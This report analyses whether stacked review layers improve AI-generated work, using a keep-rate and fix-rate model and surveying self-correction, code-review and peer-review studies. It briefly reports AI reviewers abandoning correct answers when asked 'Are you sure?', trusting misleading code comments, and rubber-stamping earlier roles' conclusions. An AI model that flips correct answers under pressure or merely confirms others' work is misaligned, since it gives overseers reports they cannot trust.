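# Do successive layers of review improve or degrade AI-generated work?

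## What a review layer does, and a simple model of a chain

A review layer is one pass in which a person or a computer model examines a piece of work and may comment on it, change it or reject it. Publishers, software companies, translation agencies and forecasting departments stacked such layers long before AI, reasoning that each reviewer catches some of what the previous one missed. Large language models (AI systems that write text and code) have made drafting and reviewing cheap, so a draft that one model writes may now go through two or three other models and then a person before anyone relies on it. But reviewers also make mistakes, and a longer chain gives them more chances to do so.

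Suppose a language model drafts a technical manual with 1,000 factual statements. Three reviewers check it in turn, and each may rewrite any statement that looks wrong. The share of correct statements could rise with every reviewer. It could rise after the first and then barely change, so that the third reviewer costs money and adds almost nothing. Or it could fall, leaving the manual worse than the AI's draft. A few lines of algebra show how the outcome depends on two properties of the reviewers and on the quality of the draft.

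### What reviewers do and how organisations arrange them

A reviewer who only comments does not change the draft. Someone else, usually the author, decides which comments to act on, and any new error (one that was absent before the layer and present after it) enters at that step. An editor changes the work directly, so the editor makes both the fixes and the new errors. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects cannot put a mistake into the text, but can let a bad draft through or throw a good one away. For this reason, *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) separates such verdicts from edits. A judge who only labels answers has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate, but these don't determine the accuracy of the final answers until someone decides what happens to the rejected ones. Verdicts are useful in an editing chain when they serve as a gate, a rule that accepts a revision only if it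 passes a check and otherwise keeps the earlier version.

In sequential review, each reviewer receives the version that the previous one left. If the second reviewer introduces a mistake, it becomes part of the text that the third receives, usually without a clean copy for comparison. In parallel review, several reviewers work independently on the same version and someone then combines their results, for instance by a vote. Some designs combine the two. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had a language model write eight solutions to each mathematics problem, put every solution through four rounds of self-criticism and correction, and took the most common final answer. Single corrections were noisy, and the vote helped to outweigh the solutions that a correction had spoiled.

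Reviewers also differ in what they know. In self-revision, a language model revises its own earlier output using only the task and that output. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) separates this from revision that draws on search results, program runs, people or other models, because a gain from outside help does not show that a model can find its own mistakes. In this report, outside evidence means information that the draft's author did not have or use, such as the error message from a failed test. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) ran each program that a model wrote and, when it failed, gave the model the error message and asked for a corrected version. A second reader who has only the draft and the same sources falls somewhere between these cases, because that reader did not write the draft but has no new facts.

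### Keep rate, fix rate and ceiling

The simplest case is work made of items that are each either right or wrong, such as the statements in the manual. Two probabilities then describe a review layer:

- The keep rate, $k$, is the probability that an item that was right before the layer is still right after it.
- The fix rate, $f$, is the probability that an item that was wrong before the layer is right after it.

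Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, proposed these two rates for language models that revise their own answers, calling them "confidence level" and "critique score". They measured keep rates from 75.7% to 99.9% and fix rates from 1.2% to 58.8% across eleven models and three sets of questions. Most of the models were much better at keeping right answers than at fixing wrong ones.

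The change in accuracy after a review shows only the net effect of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones. Reitich gave two small language models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, the same 500 arithmetic problems, then had each solve them again with the other's worked solutions in view. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

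The two rates are enough to follow accuracy down a chain. Let $a(t)$ be the share of items that are right after $t$ layers, with $a(0)$ for the draft. An item can be right after a layer in two ways. Either it was right before and survived, which happens for a share $k\,a(t-1)$ of all items, or it was wrong before and the reviewer fixed it, which happens for a share $f\,(1-a(t-1))$. Adding the two gives

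$$a(t) = k\,a(t-1) + f\,(1 - a(t-1)).$$

Collecting terms turns this into $a(t) = f + (k-f)\,a(t-1)$. There is exactly one level of accuracy, call it $C$, at which a pass changes nothing overall. Putting $C$ on both sides and solving gives

$$C = \frac{f}{1-k+f}.$$

This is the ceiling, the level towards which repeated passes by the same reviewer converge, from above or below. Subtracting $C$ from both sides of the recurrence shows how quickly they get there:

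$$a(t) - C = (k-f)\,(a(t-1) - C).$$

Each pass multiplies the distance to the ceiling by $k-f$. After $t$ passes the distance is $(k-f)^t$ times what it was at the start.

Normally $k$ is larger than $f$, since a reviewer who starts from a right answer is more likely to end on one. In one exception, Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for faults in its answers to yes/no questions, and it kept 54.6% of the right answers and fixed 62.3% of the wrong ones. With rates like those, accuracy alternates above and below the ceiling, getting closer to it with each review.

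Anyone deciding whether to pay for one more reviewer needs only the balance of the next pass. It fixes a share $f(1-a)$ of all items and breaks a share $(1-k)a$, so it helps only while

$$\frac{a}{1-a} < \frac{f}{1-k}.$$

The left side is the odds that an item is right. The right side is the reviewer's fix rate divided by the rate at which they spoil right items. The two sides are equal at the ceiling. Reitich calculates that at an accuracy of 0.75, where there are three right items for every wrong one, the fix rate has to be more than three times the spoiling rate for review to help. At 0.95, it has to be more than nineteen times the spoiling rate. A reviewer who spoils more than one in nineteen right items will therefore make a draft at 0.95 worse, even if they fix every error.

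### A worked example

Take a reviewer with a keep rate of 0.95 and a fix rate of 0.30. That sounds like a decent reviewer, who leaves nineteen out of twenty correct statements alone and repairs almost a third of the wrong ones. The ceiling is $0.30/0.35$, or 0.857, and each pass shrinks the distance to it by a factor of 0.65. Three such passes do the following to two different drafts:

| | Draft | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes | Ceiling |
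|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak draft | 0.700 | 0.755 | 0.791 | 0.814 | 0.857 |
| Strong draft | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.896 | 0.883 | 0.857 |

If the weak draft is the manual with 1,000 statements, 300 of them wrong, the first reviewer fixes 90 of the wrong statements and breaks 35 of the 700 right ones, a net gain of 55. The second reviewer's net gain is about 36 and the third's about 23. In the strong draft only 50 statements are wrong, so the same reviewer fixes 15 and breaks an average of 47.5, which leaves the draft worse than before.

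At the ceiling, this reviewer still fixes about 43 statements per pass and breaks about 43 others. A manager who counted only the corrections would think the reviewer was productive. To notice that the manual had stopped improving, the manager would also have to look at the correct statements that the reviewer had made wrong.

The ceiling depends only on the ratio $f/(1-k)$, which is 6 in this example. Doubling the fix rate to 0.60 raises the ceiling to 0.923, and so does halving the spoiling rate from 5% to 2.5%. To reach a ceiling of 0.99 with a fix rate of 0.30, the reviewer could spoil no more than about three in a thousand right statements. The keep rate matters even more for the next pass alone if the draft is already good. On a draft at 0.95, one extra point of keep rate raises accuracy nineteen times as much as one extra point of fix rate, because it applies to the 95% of items that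 are right rather than the 5% that are wrong. As AI drafts improve, it therefore becomes more important for a reviewer to avoid spoiling right items, relative to fixing wrong ones.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports similar numbers for Llama-3.1-70B, which revised its own answers to 3,270 yes/no questions about short texts. The model started at 89.3% accuracy, kept 94.6% of its right answers and fixed 35.0% of its wrong ones. Those rates imply a ceiling of about 86.5%, below the starting point, and one pass lowered accuracy to 88.2%, with 122 answers fixed and 159 broken. On the same questions, Olmo-3.1-32B started at 85.8% and fixed only 20.7% of its wrong answers, but it kept 98.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 1.7 points, toward an implied ceiling of about 93.6%.

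### How well the formula fits repeated passes

The accounting for a single pass is exact because it only counts items, but projecting it over many passes is a prediction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They derived the recurrence first for a single question, arguing that the rates cannot depend on the round number because the language model is given only its latest answer, not the history. They then derived it for a whole dataset, where the two rates are averages over the questions that are currently right or wrong. This mix can shift from round to round, so treating the rates as constant is an assumption. They checked it by plotting both rates over several rounds for one language model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, and found them nearly flat.

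The main test used eight language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and several open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Eight datasets covered school arithmetic, programming, instruction-following, general knowledge and common sense. The prompt only repeated the question, for five rounds. The researchers estimated the starting accuracy, the keep rate and the fix rate from one round of revision, then plotted the formula's predicted curve beside the observed accuracy. The curves were close together, and accuracy approached the ceiling without crossing it. Testing all 64 combinations of model and dataset was too expensive, so they ran only some, including GLM4-9B on all eight datasets and all eight models on one set of yes/no questions.

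Three consequences of the formula got tests of their own.

The final accuracy should not depend on the starting accuracy. The researchers artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct to 0%, 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%, and the final accuracy was the same in every case. Even answers that were all correct at the start got worse under review, and ended up no more accurate than answers that had all started out wrong.

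Convergence should be faster when $k-f$ is smaller. When it is 0.9, about 35% of the original gap remains after ten passes, and when it is 0.2, almost none does. Llama3-8B-Instruct, which has a lower value than Qwen2.5-7B, got closer to its ceiling in five rounds. Faster convergence isn't necessarily better, because a low value can also come from a reviewer who spoils many good answers.

The third consequence concerns a reviewer who never changes a right answer. With $k=1$ the formula becomes

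$$a(t) = 1 - (1-f)^t\,(1-a(0)),$$

which climbs to 100% for any fix rate above zero. In the worked example the weak draft would reach 0.897 after three passes instead of 0.814, and the strong draft would rise to 0.983 instead of falling. Yang and colleagues simulated this by stopping the revision of an answer as soon as it was right, and the observed curves again followed the prediction. Of course, that procedure needs someone who already knows the right answers. A gate with a good test behind it is the nearest practical substitute.

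They also produced a decline on purpose. When the prompt for revising arithmetic answers was "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B-Instruct abandoned enough correct answers for accuracy to sink towards a ceiling below its starting point. (The paper calls the ceiling an "upper bound", a name that only suits drafts that start beneath it.)

All eight language models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Somewhat newer measurements give quite different values. The counts Stav and colleagues report for self-revision by Gemini 3 Pro Preview on hard reasoning problems with open answers imply a keep rate of 99.5% and a fix rate of 9%. If those rates held, the ceiling would be about 0.95, well above the starting accuracy of 0.81, though each pass would close only about a tenth of the remaining gap. On multiple-choice questions from the expert-level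 test Humanity's Last Exam, the slightly older Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only 73% of its right answers and fixed 16% of its wrong ones, which puts the ceiling near 0.37, against a start of 0.34. Stav and colleagues measured only one revision, so it is unclear whether these rates would hold over further passes.

### Where the assumptions fail

These rates often change from pass to pass, and the most predictable reason is that easy errors tend to get fixed first. If half the errors in a draft are easy, with a 55% chance of repair per pass, and half are hard, with a 5% chance, the average fix rate on the first pass is 30%. It falls to 21% on the second pass and 14% on the third because a smaller share of the remaining errors are easy, even though the reviewer has not changed.

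Arimbur's experiment on program repair shows the same thing in real data. A program that passes its tests leaves the loop, so the keep rate is 1 and the formula predicts a climb to 100%. On 257 short Python problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.8% at the first attempt and then 86.8%, 91.8%, 93.4% and 93.8% after successive repairs. The four rounds of repair fixed about 64%, 38%, 20% and 6% of the programs still failing. If the first rate had held, 99.4% of the problems would have been solved by the end. Some errors are close to unfixable for a given reviewer. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that 53% of the total improvement came at the first repair attempt, and that in 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program ten times.

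The worked example gave the reviewer the same fix rate on the weak draft and the strong one, but a stronger author probably leaves harder errors behind. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes this idea. It reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, against 22% for the stronger DeepSeek model, whose remaining errors lay more in how it had set up the problem. Each model reviewed its own work in that study, so the difficulty of the errors and the skill of the reviewer are hard to separate. If the idea is right, though, the example's fix rate is too high for the strong draft. With a fix rate of 0.10 instead of 0.30, the ceiling drops to 0.667 and the first pass takes the draft from 0.95 to 0.908.

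The keep rate can also change over successive rounds. In free-form answers, *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found rapid early gains, after which revisions turned right answers wrong at a growing rate. Multiple-choice answers stayed stable, and wrong ones rarely changed. How right answers go wrong is fairly well documented for single rounds of checking. On materials science questions, *MatSciBench* (2025) counted 342 answers that self-revision made worse and 233 that it improved. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the language model had criticised a fault that was not there. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones. The break-even condition predicts this pattern, because easy questions start with more right answers that revision can make wrong.

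Real chains also mix reviewers. The recurrence still works one layer at a time if each layer has its own $k$ and $f$, but there is no longer a single ceiling, and the order of the reviewers matters because no one checks the last reviewer's new errors. It also matters who made the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% across 14 language models for errors in their own output, compared with the same errors from an outside source.

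Small differences in what a reviewer sees can change the rates substantially. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, but broke 100 when the prompt also contained material from a second language model. A keep rate measured in one workflow may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a similar one.

Applying the calculation to a chain of different steps is riskier still, because it treats all correct items alike, whatever happened to them earlier. Reitich tested this with a two-step chain in which one language model re-solved problems while seeing a second model's solution, and a third model then verified and corrected the result. Reitich estimated the rates on two samples of problems and used them to predict final accuracy on a third. With rates averaged over all problem types, the predictions were off by about 12 percentage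 points for pairs of linear equations and 11 points for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type cut those errors to about 2 and 6 points. So the calculation can give a rough estimate for a chain of different reviewers if someone has measured each of them on the kind of work at hand.

The formula counts every error as one error. In a technical manual, a wrong pressure limit matters more than a wrong product code, and a reviewer who fixes twenty codes and breaks one limit has probably done harm. Zhang writes the value of a revision with a weight, $\lambda$, for the cost of breaking a right answer relative to the benefit of fixing a wrong one, although the experiments themselves only use equal weights. Adding that weight to the break-even condition gives

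$$\frac{a}{1-a} < \frac{f}{\lambda\,(1-k)}.$$

If a new error does twice as much harm as a fix does good, the reviewer in the worked example should stop at 0.75 instead of 0.857. The weak draft passes 0.75 after one review. New errors may well deserve this higher weight when readers trust a text more because it was reviewed, or when the author had checked the original statement but nobody checks its replacement.

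Finally, a lot of work has no single right answer. The model can still apply to such work, because Reitich requires only a pass-or-fail rule that stays the same before and after the review, and many different programs can pass the same tests. But essays, plans and judgements of quality seldom come with such a rule, and reviewers seem to be worse at telling good work from bad without one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared how often language models revised wrong answers and right ones. On a task with definite answers, they revised the wrong ones 3 to 21 times as often, depending on the model. On subjective ratings of film reviews, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.6, so some models were about as likely to change a right rating as a wrong one.

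The word game Codenames is an even clearer case. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words, and many clues are acceptable, with no single correct one. When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its clues, it replaced the first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The scores of the other four language models in the experiment improved.

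## Finding errors in code: what a second, third or fourth reviewer adds

The fix rate is the probability that the reviewer detects an error multiplied by the probability that the repair is then correct. If a reviewer detects 60% of the errors in a program and the author correctly repairs five in six of those, the fix rate is 0.50. But every objection to correct code gives the author a reason to change it, and some of those changes lower the keep rate. Software is a good place to measure these effects because people can usually demonstrate that a program is defective.

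### How detection should add up

Suppose every reviewer finds a given error with probability $p$, whether or not the others find it. Then all $n$ reviewers miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, and at least one of them finds it with probability

$$D_n = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of finding any given error ($p = 0.4$), two reviewers find 64% of the errors on average, three find 78% and four find 87%. Each extra reviewer adds less than the one before because earlier reviewers have already found more of the errors.

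But errors differ in difficulty, and an error that one reviewer overlooks is often one that the next overlooks as well. Keep the average at 40%, but let half the errors be easy, with a 70% chance of detection, and half hard, with a 10% chance:

| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% |
| 4 | 87% | 67% |

For two reviewers, A and B, the size of the loss is easy to write down. If their chances of finding an error, $p_A$ and $p_B$, vary from error to error, then together they find an average share of

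$$D = \bar p_A + \bar p_B - \bar p_A\,\bar p_B - \mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B).$$

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the same errors are easy for both reviewers to find. In the table it is 0.09, the difference between 64% and 55%. It is negative when each reviewer is good at finding errors the other tends to miss, as a security specialist and a database specialist might be. Two such reviewers find more errors than the simple formula predicts.

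When two reviewers report few errors in common, they may have different strengths, or each may just be finding very little. If they work independently and each has a probability $p$ of finding any given error, then on average both will find a share $p/(2-p)$ of the errors that at least one of them finds. That share is 25% when $p$ is 0.4 and only 5% when $p$ is 0.1.

### The Lucent experiment

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes the most careful test with professional programmers, which ran at the telephone equipment maker Lucent Technologies from June 1994 to December 1995. The researchers worked with a team writing a compiler of more than 55,000 new lines of C++. Whenever a unit of code was ready, usually about 300 lines, they randomly chose how it would be inspected and which reviewers from a regular pool of 11 developers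 would inspect it. The reviewers read the code separately, then met with its author to agree on a list of defects, which the author repaired.

The researchers varied the number of reviewers in a session (one, two or four) and the number of sessions (one or two, with a different team in each). Where there were two sessions, they either required the author to repair the first team's defects before the second team met, or forbade it. They ruled out two sessions of four people as too expensive. The 88 inspections fell out as follows:

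| Reviewers per session | One session | Two sessions, repair between | Two sessions, no repair between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | none | none |

Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so Porter and colleagues compared the number of true defects found per thousand lines. Of the issues recorded in the meetings, 18% were true defects. The researchers left out the 60% that concerned style and readability and the 22% that led to no change. The median inspection found 12 true defects per thousand lines. The median was 18 in the first phase of the project and 10 afterwards, possibly because the developers could test new units more thoroughly once the front end of the compiler was in place. The researchers compared the densities for the separate arrangements using rank tests at a 90% confidence level, but the paper shows those densities only as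 box plots.

Two reviewers found significantly more errors than one, but four did not find significantly more than two. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two sessions made no measurable difference. Two sessions with one reviewer each did about as well as one session with two. Two sessions with two reviewers each did about as well as one session with four, and no better than one session with two.

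Repairing code between sessions turns parallel review into sequential review. The four inspections in which two-person teams worked this way did no better than other inspections from the same months. The arrangement had looked helpful at first because all four took place in the early months, when every kind of inspection was finding more defects. The researchers dropped it early in 1995, partly because it doubled the wait before the final meeting. They also dropped the single session with one reviewer because it found too few defects.

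### Why four reviewers did not beat two

This result is odd because the reviewers found mostly different defects. The median overlap between members of the same team was zero, and when two teams inspected the same unit, the second found almost none of the defects the first had found. According to the formula, low overlap should make extra reviewers valuable. If each reviewer independently finds 10% of the defects, two find 19% and four find 34%, about 80% more.

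Meetings may have cancelled some of the gain expected from larger teams. Reading alone, members of four-person teams each found as many defects as members of two-person teams, with no more overlap, so the larger teams should have brought longer lists to their meetings. But they rejected a larger share of the issues there, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of these were real defects. About 30% of defects across the experiment first came up in a meeting, but four-person teams found no more this way than two-person teams.

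Chance may also explain a good deal. Porter and colleagues simulated the experiment and concluded that five inspections per arrangement were enough to detect a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the share of defects found. But they counted a difference as detectable if more than half of the simulated comparisons came out significant, so the experiment could still miss a real difference of that size almost half the time. At the median density, an average unit yielded only three or four true defects, and counts that small vary a lot by chance. Comparing 13 four-person inspections with 26 two-person ones would probably have revealed a gain of 80%, but could easily have missed one of 20% or 30%. The comparison of repair with no repair is weaker still, since it rests on nine inspections. The third and fourth reviewers may therefore have added something, but the experiment is decent evidence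 that they added much less than the formula predicts.

The identity of the reviewers mattered more than their number. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), a follow-up analysis of the same inspections, found that about half the variation in defect counts was associated with the code's function, its size and the presence of two particular reviewers. Team size, the number of sessions and whether defects were repaired between sessions explained far less. Some regular reviewers raised few issues, while others raised many that the meetings rejected. A manager in that department would probably have gained more by choosing two reviewers well than by adding two more at random.

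### What AI reviewers find

Most of the recent tests of AI code review start from a change known to have introduced a bug. An AI agent (a language model that can open files, search and run programs) reviews the change without being told that it contains a bug. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 such changes from 98 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

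Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the other half were discovered later. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so people and Opus 5 together covered 82.1% of all the bugs. Independent reviewers with the same individual rates would have covered 86%, so shared blind spots reduced coverage by only about four points. People were somewhat better at spotting maintainability problems, while agents were somewhat better at spotting severe bugs and threats to reliability. The true combined coverage could be lower, because a test like this cannot include bugs that nobody has noticed.

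Results are worse in less favourable settings. When Yang, He and colleagues ran the same kind of test on two large proprietary codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set, and finding the rest required knowledge of the wider project. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older and smaller models, including GPT-5.2, on 174 changes to Python projects. Even the best systems found only about a third of the known defects. Having the model criticise and revise its own review raised detection by 3 to 13 percentage points. GPT-5.2, the strongest model on a single pass, gained the least.

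False alarms are harder to count, because a comment unrelated to the known bug may still be correct. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test on 1,000 past code changes, only about one in six comments from the better tools matched something human reviewers had asked for. That probably understates the tools' accuracy, because human reviewers in the newer tests overlooked many bugs. Still, *SWR-Bench* examined 100 unmatched comments about how the code functioned and attributed 48% of them to a failure to understand the surrounding code. In one, the tool warned that a variable might have the wrong type, although the same change had explicitly given it the right one.

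*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using short functions that are already known to be correct or defective. Let $h$ be the share of correct programs that a reviewer rejects, $p$ the share of defective programs that the reviewer rejects, and $d$ the share of programs that are defective. Then the share of rejections that are mistaken is

$$\frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d)+pd}.$$

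At the rates measured for six AI reviewers, 12% of rejections are of correct code if 30% of programs are defective, and 35% are if only 10% are defective. Under a different set of correctness labels, those figures are 27% and 59%. As with the break-even condition for editing, the same reviewer does more damage when the drafts are good. Asking for more elaborate reasoning isn't a dependable remedy, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that more elaborate prompts can make language models criticise correct code more often. Asking the same reviewer twice helps only a little. When the researchers sampled 167 mistaken rejections a second time, 28 became acceptances, so five in six would have remained.

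### Pooling several reviews

AI reviews are cheap enough to repeat, and repeated reviews of the same code by the same model differ a good deal, so an obvious approach is to run several in parallel and combine the results. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an AI auditor that read each of 110 defective pieces of work eight times. A single reading flagged 10.7% of them, and at least one of the eight flagged 30.0%. If the readings had been independent, the total would have been about 60%. The share of correct pieces flagged by at least one reading also rose, to 16.0%. Each additional percentage point of false alarms came with roughly 1.65 points of detection, and this ratio barely changed between the second reading and the eighth.

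Gemini 2.5 Flash improved in much the same way in *SWR-Bench*. When a further call to the model merged ten of its reviews into one, the share of requested changes it identified rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. The reported scores imply that about 17% of its comments were correct both before and after merging. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the output of AI bug-finders with the bugs that maintainers actually fixed, offers an explanation for this slow growth. Repeated runs produce a stable core of findings plus an apparently endless supply of rare ones. Pooling all the findings therefore catches more of the real bugs, and doing this with every run of one model raised detection to 26.7%. Keeping only the findings that recur gives a cleaner list, and keeping only what ten runs of another model agreed on raised precision (the share of findings that matched a fixed bug) to 10.5%.

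Some errors escape every reviewer, however many there are. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), AI reviewers looked for defects that researchers had planted in design documents. One fresh review found 50.4% of them, and three pooled reviews found 54.4%. If the reviews had missed defects independently of one another, three would have found 88%. Many of the planted defects conflicted with something said only in an earlier conversation, so reviewers who had just the document could hardly detect them. The study also tested a five-stage review workflow that ended in one consolidated report, which found only 44.9%. Including the findings from the separate stage reports would have raised that to 52.0%, so consolidation lost real defects, as the meetings at Lucent may have done.

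Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The mixed pair also found less than the 64% expected if the two models missed errors independently.

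Shared blind spots are clearest among strong models. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The best four models, from four different companies, each found between 74% and 78% of the flaws. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed the same flaw only about once. They all missed the same 24 flaws, and adding the other four models recovered only one of these. In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. An author who acted on such a comment might change the right file and leave the flaw in place.

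The table sets these results beside the formula. The last column applies it to the rates for single reviews.

| Source | Reviews combined | Single review | Combined, observed | Combined, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* | 8 by one AI auditor | 10.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* | 3 fresh AI reviews | 50.4% | 54.4% | 88% |
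| Song | 2 by different models | 37.3% and 42.7% | 56.7% | 64% |
| Yang, He and colleagues | 1 human, 1 AI | 50% and 71.9% | 82.1% | 86% |
| Yang, Yang and colleagues | 4 by different models | 74.0% to 78.1% | 90.9% | 99.7% |

One result seems to point the other way, but it is weak evidence of how many more defects a second tool would catch. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes an engineer's test of four commercial review tools on 146 code changes. Of the 617 places the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, which Osmani takes as a reason to run tools of different kinds. But not all the flags were real defects, and scattered false alarms would keep the overlap low even if all four tools found the same genuine bugs.

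Finding more defects also doesn't guarantee better code. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), one model wrote solutions to programming problems, separate calls reviewed them, and the writer then revised them once. With one reviewer, 77% of the solutions passed their tests, compared with 75% when the writer received comments from two independent reviewers together. That difference is well within random variation.

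### Reviewing code from the same model family

A model that misunderstands something when it writes code may well misunderstand it again when it reviews that code. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested this with programs that language models had converted from Python 2 to Python 3. The two versions handle some operations differently, such as dividing whole numbers, so a converted program can run without errors but give different answers. When the models reviewed their own conversions, they caught about 68% of these changes in behaviour. But one model approved all of its own mistakes, while the model that made the most mistakes caught all of them. In some of the failures, the model correctly stated how the two versions differ but still concluded that the program's behaviour had not changed.

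In Song's experiment, the original model was a slightly better reviewer of code than GPT-5.4. It found fewer of the planted errors (36.7% against 40.0%), but more of its comments were right (46.9% against 35.6%). On tutorials, every outside model did better than the original one. This is a weak test of family blindness, because the Claude model had planted the errors deliberately, and a model may recognise an error it made on purpose more easily than one it made through misunderstanding. Song does show that reviews by the same model overlap more. Two separate sessions with one model shared 52% to 62% of their combined findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions with different models.

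An older model can add almost nothing to a review by a newer model from the same family. In the security test, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol found. Adding the older model to the newer one would have yielded a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

### When reviewers rely on one another

This arithmetic assumes that reviewers work just as hard when they know that others are checking too, which may not be true. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 60% of the errors. In a chain of two, the first might find only 40% because someone else will look later, and the second only 20% because someone has already looked. Together they find $1 - 0.6 \times 0.8$, or 52%, which is worse than one careful reviewer. This can happen only if both make less effort, because either one working carefully would still find 60%. If their detection rates fall equally,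 each has to drop below 37% before the pair does worse than one careful reviewer. Smaller drops can still remove most of the expected gain. Two reviewers who each find 45% would together find 70%, compared with 84% for two careful ones.

The most direct evidence on people is a controlled study of expert developers, summarised by Yang, He and colleagues. AI-generated reviews redirected the developers' attention, and they found more minor issues but no more serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. This fits the idea that they did less of their own searching because they were checking the AI's comments, although the AI reviews may have identified few serious defects. Either way, the result is a reason to treat the 82.1% for a person and an agent together as optimistic, because that figure combines reviews done separately, while in practice the person would often see the agent's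 comments while reviewing.

AI reviewers can also rely too much on what they are told. In the same paper, some agents missed bugs because they trusted a misleading description of the change or a misleading comment in the code. Song describes an earlier pilot with a chain of three AI roles, a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later roles could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. In the main experiment, which was better controlled, the Claude model found 53 of the 150 planted errors when it reviewed its own work twice in the same conversation. Replacing the second pass with a fresh review by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 77. The second reviewer was then a different model and also started fresh, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from each change.

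Agreement among reviewers can be falsely reassuring even when some of them were told to disagree. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to refute the claim, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used security library, had a serious cryptographic flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Some evidence also goes against this worry. At Lucent, reviewers in four-person teams found as many defects when reading alone as reviewers in two-person teams, even though they knew three colleagues had the same code. They also had to bring their findings to a meeting, which may have kept them careful. Seeing earlier work doesn't always make a reviewer less effective either. In the tests by Pereira and colleagues, the second pass started from the model's first review, and detection rose for every model.

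A new layer can also cover work that nobody was really checking. Osmani reports that after Anthropic introduced AI code review internally, the share of its code changes that received a substantive review rose from 16% to 54%. The figure comes from a company that sells such a tool, and it measures reviews, not defects found. But when a change would otherwise have been approved after only a glance, the AI had little careful human review to displace.

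## Journal editing and peer review: from comments to a better manuscript

Reviewers for an academic journal usually change nothing themselves. An editor sends a manuscript to two or three researchers in the field, they write comments, and the authors decide how to respond. After one or more rounds of this, the journal's own staff edit the accepted text. As with code, the fix rate depends on the probability $p$ that a reviewer notices a fault and the probability $r$ that the rewrite then removes it. Between the two comes the probability $u$ that the author acts on the comment, so that

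$$f = p\,u\,r.$$

If a reviewer notices 30% of the faults in a manuscript, the author acts on 70% of those comments, and 80% of the rewrites succeed, then about 17% of the faults get fixed. Even if the reviewer noticed every fault, the same author would fix only 56% of them.

Authors can also refuse a mistaken comment, a protection they lose when an editor rewrites the text directly. But authors who need a reviewer's approval have a reason to make changes they disagree with, and *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* reports that reviewers of randomised trials sometimes suggest inappropriate revisions.

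### Where comments lose their value

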